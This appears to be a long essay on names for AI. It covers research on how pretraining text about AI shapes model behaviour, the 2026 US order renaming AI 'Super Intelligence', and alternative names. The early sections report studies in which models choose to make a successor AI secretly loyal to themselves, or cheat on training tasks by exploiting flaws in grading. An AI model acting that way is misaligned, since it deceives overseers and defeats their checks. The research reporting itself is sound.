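What people write about AI can change language models, because their training text includes news stories about AI, science fiction and research papers on how AI might go wrong. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out the theory that a model learns to simulate many characters, each with its own traits and values, while learning to predict text. If so, telling a model that it is an AI assistant may lead it to simulate whatever character its training texts associate with those words.

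In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such texts affect how models behave. They trained four versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each. One version learned from ordinary text, and another from ordinary text with most of the documents that discussed AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus specially written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one version's training text and well in the other's.

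The researchers then had each version act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions in each of thousands of situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues call the second kind of choice *misaligned*, meaning it goes against what the people responsible for the system want. They based the extra documents on 2,671 of the questions and held out another 1,503, for which they wrote no documents.

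| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions the documents hadn't covered. The bad stories made little difference. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent may reflect no preference as much as a tendency towards misalignment.

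Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training as assistants. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with good stories chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version with ordinary text. The version with bad stories now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They had the resources for only one training run per version. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting well during a long task.

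Larger models and a harder test gave less encouraging results. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a model of about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of text, much of it about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. Later, when the fair choice was no longer the most profitable, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

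But when just 2 per cent of the practice examples favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as much as before. Training texts about AI can therefore have a more lasting effect on how a model describes itself than on how it acts. The texts also worked less well for rules that the practice examples didn't cover. They worked even less well when they only stated that dispatchers keep those rules and gave no examples of dispatchers doing so.

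*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Some models learn to cheat on their training tasks, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how software marks their work, and then behave worse in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that such cheating is acceptable can prevent the bad behaviour from spreading. The researchers tried to achieve the same effect with documents that presented cheating as compatible with good conduct. The model professed this belief, even under hostile questioning, but the bad behaviour still spread.

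*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) comes closest to testing the label "AI". Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on one of two sets of 5,400 documents that favoured concern for animals. One set stated that AI systems naturally develop such concern. The other presented it as good practice in general and excluded documents that mentioned AI or machine learning. The copies trained on the first set scored noticeably higher for compassion on a test of 26 questions about animal welfare. Ordinary further training on example questions and answers greatly reduced the scores.

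This suggests that a model treats statements about "AI" as more relevant to its own behaviour than statements about the world in general. However, the two sets differed in more than the label, since only one described how AI systems behave. All these experiments changed how the texts described AI but kept the name. To test the effect of the name, researchers could train one model on the original texts and another on the same texts with "artificial intelligence" replaced by "synthetic intelligence", then give both models the same questions.

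If a developer changed only the name it uses for its own model, to "synthetic intelligence" for example, the model might draw less on decades of stories about AI, good and bad. That might help, since Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on text with little about AI made fewer misaligned choices than one trained on ordinary text. But the model would probably treat the new name as another word for AI, and people would soon write stories about synthetic intelligence too.

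## The 2026 United States order to say "super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would "officially" rename artificial intelligence, because the existing name made the technology seem "fake". Lee (2026) reports in *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* that a State Department official emailed one of the department's bureaus the same day, telling its diplomats to write "Super Intelligence" in all their documents and to say "SI" in their remarks.

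Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation. The vote is weak evidence of whether people wanted a new name, since the old name was not an option and the voters were Trump's followers.

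On 29 September he signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

### What the order changes

The order tells federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording unless someone amends them. webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that historical records are also exempt. It also quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the order applies. Officials who enforce laws about artificial intelligence still have to acknowledge those terms, and the order allows this because it applies only as far as the law permits.

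The order does not bind anyone outside the executive branch, so businesses, researchers and journalists do not have to change what they say. *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"* (Silverman, 2026) notes that a president has broad authority over how agencies communicate, and that American courts give the government considerable freedom to choose its own words. But an order cannot override an act of Congress.

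The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever is already defined in federal law as artificial intelligence, so the new name covers the same machines as the old one, including programs that recommend films. This definition was meant to be temporary. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send Congress a proposed definition of Super Intelligence and to recommend changes to existing laws.

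Wiley expected the new definition to build on a speech Kratsios had given to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In it he stressed economic growth and scientific discovery, opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation, and described American work on testing models. These policies don't help anyone decide which machines count as super intelligent.

The 60 days ended on 28 November. It is unclear whether Kratsios had sent Congress a draft by then. On 6 December, Giella still gave the old statutory definition as the meaning of the new name.

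### "Much more than imitate"

The order argues that today's most capable ("frontier") systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". According to Stanciuc, a White House fact sheet also makes the imitation claim, saying that the name "artificial intelligence" implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

The order's description of frontier systems is largely true. Language models begin by imitating human writing, but a model that proves a previously unproved theorem is not repeating a proof it has read. However, the order also assumes that "artificial" means "imitation" in English, and the ratings that Ross and colleagues collected suggest otherwise. Nobody has proposed renaming artificial satellites, though they also do much more than imitate the Moon.

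The order also says that the technology far exceeds what people envisioned when the name first came into use. That may be true of the methods, since the Dartmouth proposal did not describe anything like a system trained on a large share of the world's writing. But the proposal already aimed to cover every feature of intelligence, so the technology has not exceeded its ambition. If anything, the proposers expected too much too soon, as they thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer.

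The reason given for the order also applies only to the most advanced systems, while the new name applies to everything the statutory definition covers. Even if frontier systems deserve a grander name, that is no reason to give it to a program that sorts applications for fishing permits.

The word "super" still compares machines with people. The prefix means "above", and in discussions of AI it has always meant above the human level. "Artificial" describes where a machine comes from, which we can know without testing anyone, but we have to compare a machine with people to find out whether it is superintelligent. The new name therefore depends on that comparison more than the old one does.

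Trump may only mean that the technology is excellent. In December he said that it "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", which sounds more like the everyday adjective than a technical term. Read that way, the name doesn't measure machines against people, but it becomes praise, which doesn't suit a category that includes bad products. Even the best systems would deserve that praise more for their mathematics than for their ability to count mugs.

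Elsewhere the order praises the systems because they "amplify human ingenuity". That describes a tool that makes people better at what they do, rather than a mind that outdoes them, and Dekeyser and Whitehead's "augmented intelligence" would suit it better than the name Trump chose. The order also keeps the word "intelligence". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, summed up the plan as dropping "the 'A' in AI", but Bender and others who think machines don't deserve the word object mainly to the "I".

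### The older meaning of "superintelligence"

The new name already had another meaning. Soon after the UN speech, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was "an existing term of art".

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made its title the usual term, and defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Guy Zidkia, the head of the company mylo AI, gave Giella much the same definition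 in December 2026.

In this older sense, "superintelligence" marks a threshold, and much of the debate about AI safety concerns what would happen if a machine crossed it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and doubted that people could keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are. The order uses the same word for a whole category of systems, most of which are nowhere near the threshold and some of which have been in ordinary offices for decades.

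Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left of American politics, proposed banning superintelligence the day after Trump's speech. Sanders repeated the demand in the week of Giella's report. Under the order's definition, a ban would cover film recommendations and spam filters. A bill can define its own terms, so courts need not be confused, but voters could confuse the two meanings when they hear that the White House is running a Super Intelligence competition for children and that a senator wants superintelligence banned. Giella notes that the industry usually writes the term as one word and Trump writes it as two, with capitals, but the two forms sound the same.

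Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to keep "AI" and "superintelligence" distinct. He predicted that from the start of 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it was referring to a frontier language model that was "close to" superintelligence or had reached it, which is the term's older technical sense. If "Super Intelligence" came to mean all AI, people who worry about AI reaching that level would need a new word for it, and would have to explain it to a public that had only just begun to recognise the old one.

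### For and against the new name

Its supporters have given several reasons. Trump says that the name is more accurate. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told Silverman that the government should use a name reflecting "the full promise and opportunities of this technology", and that the new name reinforces a focus on innovation and the economy. Zidkia, more modestly, thinks that the field was already moving from specialised programs towards more versatile systems, and that the new term reflects this shift.

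Each of these arguments has some merit. "Artificial" does have unflattering uses, and there is no special reason to keep a phrase just because it was chosen in 1955. A government that expects a technology to transform the economy may reasonably want a name that makes citizens take it seriously. Such a name could help those who fear the technology as well as those who sell it, since "super" suggests power, which can be dangerous.

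But Huston's reasons are about promotion, and they could all hold even if the name were inaccurate. A name that advertises "full promise" might also win new users and then disappoint them, as the competent-sounding descriptions did in Khadpe and colleagues' experiments. If the name describes where the technology is heading, as Zidkia says, it doesn't yet describe the technology, and agencies have to use the name now.

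Four commentators objected to the change on separate grounds. Tewari objected that "artificial intelligence" is the established name of a field. Seventy years of journals, textbooks and degree courses use it, and an agency that stops using it makes its own work harder to find. Willison defended the label in the same way, and the argument holds even if the label is a poor description. It shows only that changing the name now has a drawback, not that the field chose well in 1955.

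Litt thought that the new name puts too little stress on artifice. Trump complained that "artificial" sounds fake, but the word also means that people made the technology. That matters when it goes wrong, because its makers can answer for it. "Super Intelligence" doesn't indicate that anyone made it. This worry is reasonable, but no experiment has yet tested whether the adjective affects whom people blame.

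Sinha feared that such metaphors misdirect regulation. If lawmakers picture a single mind that towers over people, they may write rules for that and neglect the ordinary software that decides who gets a loan or a job interview. The experiments that called crime a beast or a virus give this only weak support, because their results conflict. The name could cause trouble more directly, because officials and companies may have to work with two vocabularies. Wiley warns that federal wording could diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own rules, all of which use "AI". In *AI by any other name*, Dickey similarly describes the order as a terminology problem for the people who run such programmes, with no change so far in the legal definitions.

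Thorne objected to the procedure, arguing that names in science and technology come from consensus, not decree. The history of "artificial intelligence" only partly fits this view. McCarthy more or less decreed the name when he put it at the top of a funding proposal, and the consensus came afterwards. But he could not order anyone to use it, and Newell and Simon resisted it for years.

### Who took it up

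According to Giella, agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. The State Department's web page on Pax Silica, a scheme to strengthen the AI supply chain, introduces it as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but later uses "AI" four times. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, half of the twelve projects it listed for its Office of Science had "AI" in their names, including AXIS, or "AI-extended Interfacial Separations". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, has said it is working to bring the new term into its communications.

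Giving a new body a new name is easier than renaming an existing one. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that in October Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a group with the new name. Yet Clayton had said "AI" when he spoke to reporters after a White House lunch for technology executives. The menu above the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order also still included "Lead the World in AI" and a link to "AI.Gov".

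The new name is less widely used outside the executive branch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 30 September that keeps "artificial intelligence" in use at state agencies, regardless of federal usage. Xinhua's *特朗普称将在相关文件中"正式禁用"AI一词* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency, noted in late October that American media still mainly used the old name. It also mentioned a *Wall Street Journal* article that had called the change a big mistake. *Newsweek* used the old name for its own software in a note at the end of Silverman's story about Trump's plan to ban the term "AI", which says that staff produced the story with the help of "Martyn, our AI assistant".

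Stanciuc reports that pages of the order that Trump posted online carried his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Their signatures are weak evidence of what the companies will call their products, because the president regulates their industry. In December, an executive at Meta held the title "chief AI officer".

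Trump responded by calling people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and on 27 October he announced that the government would soon be "BANNING" the term. On 28 November, the deadline for a definition, he complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He added that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new name mandatory.

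The SEC regulates what companies tell investors, so it has some means of enforcing the name. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Orwellian Effort To Force A 'Mandatory' AI Rebrand* cites a Bloomberg report that the agency could define the terms and then treat other wording as misleading, or open inquiries into companies that don't adopt the name in their filings. The first method could easily backfire, because an investor who knows the older meaning of "Super Intelligence" may think a firm that sells it has built a machine smarter than any person, even if the product is a spam filter.

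Bream kept saying "AI". *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* (Charles, 2026) reports that she told a senator on her programme that "the questions are still the same" whatever one calls it. Her colleague Brit Hume wrote that Trump can say "Super Intelligence" but nobody else has to. Charles Gasparino of Fox Business looked forward to breaking any such rule, and the former Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene posted "Artificial Intelligence" five times in a row.

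### Names by order

Orders can change the names people use. In November 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that it would rename monkeypox "mpox" and accept both names for a year. Health agencies and newspapers largely followed, although the WHO could not punish anyone for saying "monkeypox". The WHO had advantages that Trump lacks. Doctors already looked to it for the names of diseases, "mpox" had no other meaning, and using the word did not signal support for anyone.

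The American order had been in force for about ten weeks when Giella described its effects. Those effects show that a president can quickly get new words onto government web pages, but that the old ones are hard to remove even there. Ten weeks is too short to show whether the name will last. Schoolchildren who meet "Super Intelligence" in a White House competition may find it natural in ten years, or a later president may revoke the order.

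The case is poor evidence about the wording, because people were also responding to Trump's backing of the new name. Once he had called the people who say "AI" the enemy, using either name became a way of taking sides. Newsom's order came one day after Trump's, which left little time to consider what the adjective means. The dissent among conservatives is also weak evidence. Hume and Gasparino, who work for a network that often supports Trump, objected to compulsion, and would presumably have said the same about an order to write "synthetic intelligence". So if the new name fails, it won't follow that people are content with "artificial", and if it spreads through company filings, that may show only that companies fear the SEC.

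An experiment could separate the effect of the name from the effect of its sponsor. Researchers would describe the same system to everyone, calling it "super intelligence" for half the participants and "synthetic intelligence" for the rest. They would tell half of each group that Trump had chosen the name and the other half that a society of engineers had. If Democrats disliked "super intelligence" only when told that Trump had chosen it, the problem would be the sponsor. The word "super" would be the problem if participants from both parties expected too much of the system under that name, regardless of who they were told had chosen it. The study would also have to be done abroad, because most Americans probably already know that Trump chose the name.

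## Proposed names for non-biological minds

Most of the suggested replacements for "artificial intelligence" keep the noun and change the adjective. They don't help Bender and others who think that machines aren't intelligent, but they might help people who accept "intelligence" and find "artificial" misleading or insulting. A good name should pass five tests:

1. It is true of the things it names.
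2. It covers the right cases and leaves out the rest.
3. It doesn't make people the standard.
4. It doesn't prejudge whether those things are sentient.
5. People can understand it and are willing to use it.

A name can stay in use without passing all five tests, as "starfish" has. The cases a name should cover also depend on its purpose. A law on automated decisions has to cover software that sorts loan applications, but a philosopher who asks which machines might suffer can probably ignore that software.

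### Silicon intelligence

Supporters of "silicon intelligence" want a name that describes what these systems are made of without judging them. Human thought depends on carbon chemistry and computers depend on silicon, so "silicon intelligence" and "carbon intelligence" would sound like equals. Supporters would use the name only for advanced systems such as language models, where the question of feelings arises, and not for calculators or thermostats.

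The supporters argue mainly by comparing "artificial" with a slur. Groups have often given degrading names to the people they mistreated, and the names made the mistreatment easier to justify. The supporters claim that "artificial" works the same way, because it now suggests a fake, and nobody owes a fake mind any consideration. They don't claim that anyone treats AI as badly as the victims of slavery or genocide were treated. They think the word's politeness makes it more dangerous, because people who use it without malice have no reason to question it.

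They also argue that ignoring systems that suffer would be terribly wrong, while showing concern for systems that feel nothing would only lose us some efficiency. They think a dismissive name makes the first mistake more likely.

The comparison with slurs is weak. A slur expresses contempt for a group that usually also has a neutral name, whereas "artificial intelligence" is the neutral name. McCarthy chose it to announce a grand ambition, and even people who campaign for the welfare of AI use it. The victims of slurs could obviously suffer, and the slurs helped others disregard that. Whether AI suffers at all is disputed, so the comparison takes much of its force from cases in which nobody could seriously doubt that the victims suffered.

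"Pest" might be a better comparison. Someone who calls a rat a pest has already partly decided how to treat it, even if they don't hate rats. "Artificial" could work the same way and do unintended harm, but no experiment has yet tested whether it does.

The argument about risk understates the harm that misplaced concern could do. Thomas Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, takes the possibility of machine suffering seriously, but he thinks the most immediate danger is that many people will wrongly believe that machines are conscious. He calls such beliefs "social hallucinations" and fears that they could damage people's mental health and lead to new religious or populist movements. A name that invites sympathy for machines could therefore also do harm.

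Supporters have also asked chatbots what they think of "silicon intelligence", and the chatbots approved. One denied having feelings, then described some unease in the same reply. This is very weak evidence, because chatbots readily flatter people and echo human talk of feelings.

"Silicon" accurately describes the chips that run today's models, but it also describes the chips in calculators and many thermostats, which supporters of the name want to leave out. Pencil lead contains carbon and beach sand contains silicon, so the material explains little about why a brain or a computer can solve problems. Nobody outside this debate speaks of "carbon intelligence". Some people would surely also confuse "silicon" with "silicone".

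### Living neurons and programs that move

"Silicon intelligence" would be a poor name for a system that the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners described in 2022, because living cells did the learning. They reported that about 800,000 brain cells, some human and some from mice, had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. The cells grew on a chip whose electrodes signalled the ball's position to them, and their activity moved the paddle. They received a predictable signal after a hit and a random one after a miss, and their play improved within minutes.

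A language model raises the opposite problem. Its weights are numbers, which engineers can copy from one computer to another. Some companies have built processors out of gallium arsenide instead of silicon, and a model moved to such a machine would give essentially the same answers as before. A name that refers to silicon would no longer fit the model, even though its abilities had not changed.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that consciousness depends on the right computations, whatever the hardware, and that a conscious program could survive a transfer between computers. They also propose that two beings that work in the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials or came into existence in different ways. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to be wary of "silicon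 intelligence", which draws attention to a being's material, and of "artificial" and "synthetic", which draw attention to its origin.

But we use many names for differences that don't affect moral status. We call people "Norwegian" because of where they come from, and we don't conclude that they matter less. A name based on a mind's material would be a problem only if people treated the material as a reason to care less, and some people do. Some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious, so they treat the material as evidence about whether there is anyone to care about.

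### Digital minds

"Digital" would still be accurate if the hardware changed, because it describes how a system stores and processes information. It would also be useful to lawmakers as a reminder that such minds can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software is quick and easy to copy exactly. A company could delete one digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully educated copy of the latest version, whereas people need nine months to produce a baby and many years to educate it. If digital minds could vote, anyone who could afford enough computers could create a majority. In a later paper, Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that societies would have to either regulate the creation of such minds or change the principle of one person, one vote.

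The word "mind" causes more trouble. In 2020 the two philosophers introduced digital minds as machine minds with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to reason and decide for themselves. Three years later they wrote that only "some" digital minds might be sentient. Readers can easily miss the difference. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the phrase as "conscious agents", which makes every digital mind conscious by definition. A reader who then calls ChatGPT a digital mind implies, without meaning to, that it is sentient.

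The phrase is catching on among people who study that question. Cody Fenwick wrote about the moral status of digital minds for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists the subject among the world's top emerging challenges. The phrase suits that debate, where everyone knows that the minds may be hypothetical. It doesn't suit a spam filter, and it excludes the neurons that played Pong. It covers a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain better than "artificial intelligence" does. Bostrom and Shulman believe that a sufficiently accurate simulation would be conscious and could count as that person's survival.

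### Non-biological intelligence

The inventor Ray Kurzweil often used the term "nonbiological intelligence" in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected people to merge with their machines until most of their own intelligence was nonbiological. The term suits that forecast because "artificial intelligence" would be a confusing name for part of a person's mind.

The name is true of every language model and stays true if the model moves to other hardware. It also covers the simulated brain. It leaves out the living neurons, and leaving them out may be right for some purposes, since anyone who grows human cells has to follow rules that don't apply to software.

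The usual objection to "non-biological intelligence" is that it defines a thing by what it lacks. "Non-biological" treats biology as the normal case, as "non-white" treats being white. But writers on animal ethics deliberately use "non-human animal" because it reminds readers that humans are animals too. "Non-biological intelligence" could similarly remind people that their own intelligence is only the biological kind. It also contrasts machines with all living things rather than with humans alone, which puts people in the same group as crows and octopuses. The phrase still doesn't describe what these systems are, and it could equally apply to an intelligence that nobody made.

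The term "non-biological" may not be neutral about sentience either. A listener who believes that only living things can feel will take it to mean "unfeeling". But that reading comes mostly from the listener's belief, and someone who believes otherwise can use the term without contradiction.

### Synthetic and machine intelligence

"Synthetic" comes from a Greek word for putting things together. As we have seen, Haugeland preferred it because a synthetic diamond is a real diamond. Metzinger prefers "synthetic phenomenology" to "artificial consciousness" because it can include organoids, small pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. ("Phenomenology" here means conscious experience.) He considers organoids neither artificial nor natural, because people only partly made them and they didn't arise by ordinary reproduction. His phrase also recalls synthetic biology, a field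 in which engineers design living systems. Cortical Labs similarly calls its technology "synthetic biological intelligence".

This is the best argument for "synthetic", but it relies on a strict meaning of "artificial". An artificial lake consists of natural water, and by Simon's broad definition, which included corn and cattle, an organoid in a laboratory dish is artificial too. "Synthetic" also has unflattering associations, from cheap fabrics to the "fake" and "superficial" chatbots in the personality studies. AI researchers already use "synthetic data" for data that a computer generated as a substitute for real data, which is close to the meaning that supporters of the new name want to avoid. Metzinger's word for the whole class of systems, "postbiotic", has a worse problem, because shoppers may know it from food supplements.

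The public is more likely to adopt "machine intelligence" because people understand it at once and researchers have used it since Turing's time. It is true of language models on any hardware, doesn't mention people and makes clear what has the intelligence, but it fits living neurons badly. It is harder to judge whether the name leaves sentience open, because people call someone a machine either to praise their stamina or to complain that they have no feelings. Dekeyser and Whitehead complain that the phrase sets people too far apart from their technology, but this applies to nearly every name on the list.

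### Alien intelligence

In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2015) suggested that AI "could just as well stand for Alien Intelligence". He argued that human thinking is one of many possible kinds, and that machines are valuable because they think differently. A self-driving car, for example, is useful because it won't drive like easily distracted people. He expected that questions such as the nature of dark matter would need several kinds of mind working together. He predicted that people would find it hard to accept answers from such minds, as they were already uneasy about mathematical proofs by computer.

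The historian Yuval Noah Harari also uses "alien", but as a warning. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that people would be terrified if an alien species were due to arrive in five years and take power from them, even if it might also cure cancer. He said we are in that situation, except that the threat is coming from California. Davis and Francis (2025) explain in *Alien Intelligence* that Harari wants the new name to signal that AI acts by itself instead of serving as a tool, and that it can infiltrate human systems. Since one writer chose "alien" to make people hopeful and Harari chose it to make them afraid, listeners can't tell from the word alone which to feel.

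Unlike the other adjectives, "alien" does correct the expectation that a machine's strengths and weaknesses will match a person's. Someone who thinks of a system as alien would be less surprised if it could prove theorems but miscounted mugs.

The main objection to "alien" is that these systems grew out of human culture, so the word describes some of their mechanism but almost none of their content. A visitor from another planet would not know English, use decimal numbers or finish our proverbs. Language models do all of this because they learned from our books and conversations, from which they also picked up our prejudices. Even Claude, which adds numbers in an unfamiliar way, explains its sums as a school textbook would.

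"Alien" also fails the test about people more clearly than "artificial" does. Something is alien only in relation to someone, here us, so the name describes machines by how different they are from people. Aliens in films usually have feelings, or at least intentions, so the word may lead listeners to assume that AI has them too. Because aliens come from elsewhere, the word also makes it easier to forget that particular companies built these systems. Harari's remark about California reminds listeners of those companies, but people who hear only "alien intelligence" don't get that reminder.

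### Diverse intelligence and kinship

In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, the biologist Michael Levin says he thinks the argument about AI is too narrow. He studies "diverse intelligence", a field that also covers single cells, organs, people with electronic implants, and "hybrots", which are robots controlled by living nerve cells. People used to judge a being by what it looked like, what it was made of and where it came from. Levin argues that these criteria no longer work as moral guides, because engineers can now mix living and manufactured parts in almost any proportion.

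Levin also thinks a word such as "machine" or "robot" shows which tools the speaker plans to use, rather than what a thing really is. An engineer who calls a cell a machine will try to rewire it, a colleague who calls it a learner may try to train it, and experiments will show which approach works better. This view challenges the test of truth, since several names could be useful for the same thing without any of them being the true one. But some names are still worse than others because they get the facts wrong, as "silicon intelligence" would for a model running on gallium arsenide.

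"Diverse intelligence" covers all the awkward cases, including the neurons on the chip. But it also covers people and octopuses, so it can't replace "artificial intelligence" in a sentence about ChatGPT. It works as the name of a field but not of a single system, because "diverse" describes a group.

Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), in *Making Kin with the Machines*, ask how machines might fit into the networks of kinship that many Indigenous traditions extend to animals, plants and stones. They were answering a manifesto by Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who had proposed the term "extended intelligence". They considered the term too narrow because it still put humans at the centre.

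Three of the four authors write from different traditions. The Hawaiian contributor renames AI "ʻĀIna", a play on *ʻāina*, the word for the land that feeds people. The name suggests that people should treat machines as they would whatever nourishes them. The Plains Cree contributor explains that his language divides everything into animate and inanimate, without ranking one above the other. A record player is animate but a radio is not, and some toys become animate while a child plays with them. When he asked the Cree language keeper Keith Goulet whether AI could be kin, Goulet began by working out the terms of address, such as *nisîmis* for a younger sibling. Goulet would accept an AI into his circle, "but with a proviso", and said he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

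The Lakota contributor starts from what computers are made of. Computers contain minerals from the earth, and in Lakota thought stones are ancestors that know and speak, so a respectful relationship with AI would have to include the mines those minerals come from. On this view, a machine's material matters morally whether or not silicon can think. Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, would ask only whether the finished system has experiences.

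The four authors don't claim to represent their communities. The Cree contributor reports that at a dinner he held in early 2018, most of his Native friends opposed treating AI as kin, some of them vehemently. One later wrote that AI had already developed as an exploitative, capitalist technology. The later *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops Position Paper* also states that there is no single Indigenous perspective.

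Kinship is more a proposal about how to behave than a name for a category, so the five tests fit it awkwardly. Of the proposals here, it best avoids making people the standard. It starts with the relationship, without first settling whether a machine is sentient. Western philosophy has a similar idea. Bostrom and Shulman cite Mary Anne Warren's view that pets' relationships with people give them a higher moral status than their abilities alone would. But most English speakers would take "kin" to mean that the machine already matters for its own sake. A company could also exploit the word, for instance to sell a chatbot as a member of the family, which is close to what the dinner guest feared.

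The table sums up how the names do, assuming that machines can be intelligent and that "artificial" means "made by people".

| Name | True? | Right cases? | Avoids people as the standard? | Leaves sentience open? | Understood and adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Silicon intelligence | On present chips | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly used |
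| Digital minds | Disputed | Software only | Yes | No | By specialists |
| Non-biological intelligence | Yes | Not living neurons | Yes | Mostly | Clear but rare |
| Synthetic intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Clear but rare |
| Machine intelligence | Yes | Not living neurons | Yes | Mostly | Clear, once common |
| Alien intelligence | Partly | Mostly | No | Not quite | Easily misunderstood |
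| Diverse intelligence | Yes | Far too many | Yes | Yes | By specialists |
| Kin | Depends on the tradition | Far too many | Yes | Not in ordinary English | In few communities |

"Synthetic intelligence" covers non-biological minds slightly better than "artificial intelligence" does, but it is used far less. Whether the better coverage justifies changing the name depends on how disruptive the change would be.

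### The case for keeping "artificial"

The Sentience Institute, a research group that wants people to take the interests of possible sentient machines seriously, chose to keep the adjective "artificial", though it has an obvious motive to drop any insulting one. Pauketat (2021), in *The Terminology of Artificial Sentience*, compares many terms for these entities and favours "artificial sentience", partly because "artificial" is more common in the relevant discussions than "synthetic" or "digital". She worries about vague concepts, which readers understand in different ways and policymakers tend to avoid. An unfamiliar adjective would add to the vagueness. In its public surveys, the institute asks about "artificial beings" and "robots/AIs".

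The important change in Pauketat's phrase, "artificial sentience", is from "intelligence" to "sentience". The phrase refers only to machines that can feel, so a person can use it while believing that no such machine exists yet. Pauketat also considers "non-biological sentience", which might put more stress on "sentience" by contrasting with "biological sentience". A month later, her colleague Ali Ladak conceded in *Assessing Sentience in Artificial Entities* (2021) that "artificial sentience" may be too vague for judging a particular system. The word "sentience" can also mislead. When the Cortical Labs team called its neurons sentient, it meant that they adapted to signals from outside, but other scientists objected that most readers would think of feelings.

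Lewis, who co-wrote the kinship essay, thinks that "artificial" does harm. In an interview with Garcia in *There Is No "Artificial" Intelligence*, he said that the word lets people distance themselves from the technology and forget that it is "a product of human effort", so engineers can shift their responsibility to the machine. Litt drew the opposite conclusion when he criticised "Super Intelligence" for playing down the human makers. The dictionary definition of "artificial" supports Litt, but Lewis is talking about how people understand the word, and only an experiment on blame could show who is right.

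Willison, the programmer who defends the label, bases his decision on a practical point. He admits that there are many good arguments against "artificial intelligence" and that he has been uncomfortable with it himself. For a year he wrote "large language models" instead, but he had to explain the phrase at the start of every article. It was also becoming inaccurate, because the models had begun to handle pictures, and some people were already switching to "large multimodal models". In the corrected version of his argument, Willison says he would rather spend his time explaining what the systems can do than persuading people to call them something else. He stresses that this is a personal decision and that others may reasonably choose differently. *Naming Policy*, a note by another blogger, adopts "large language models" because "intelligence" carries centuries of doubtful claims about what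 it is to be human. The note does not object to "artificial".

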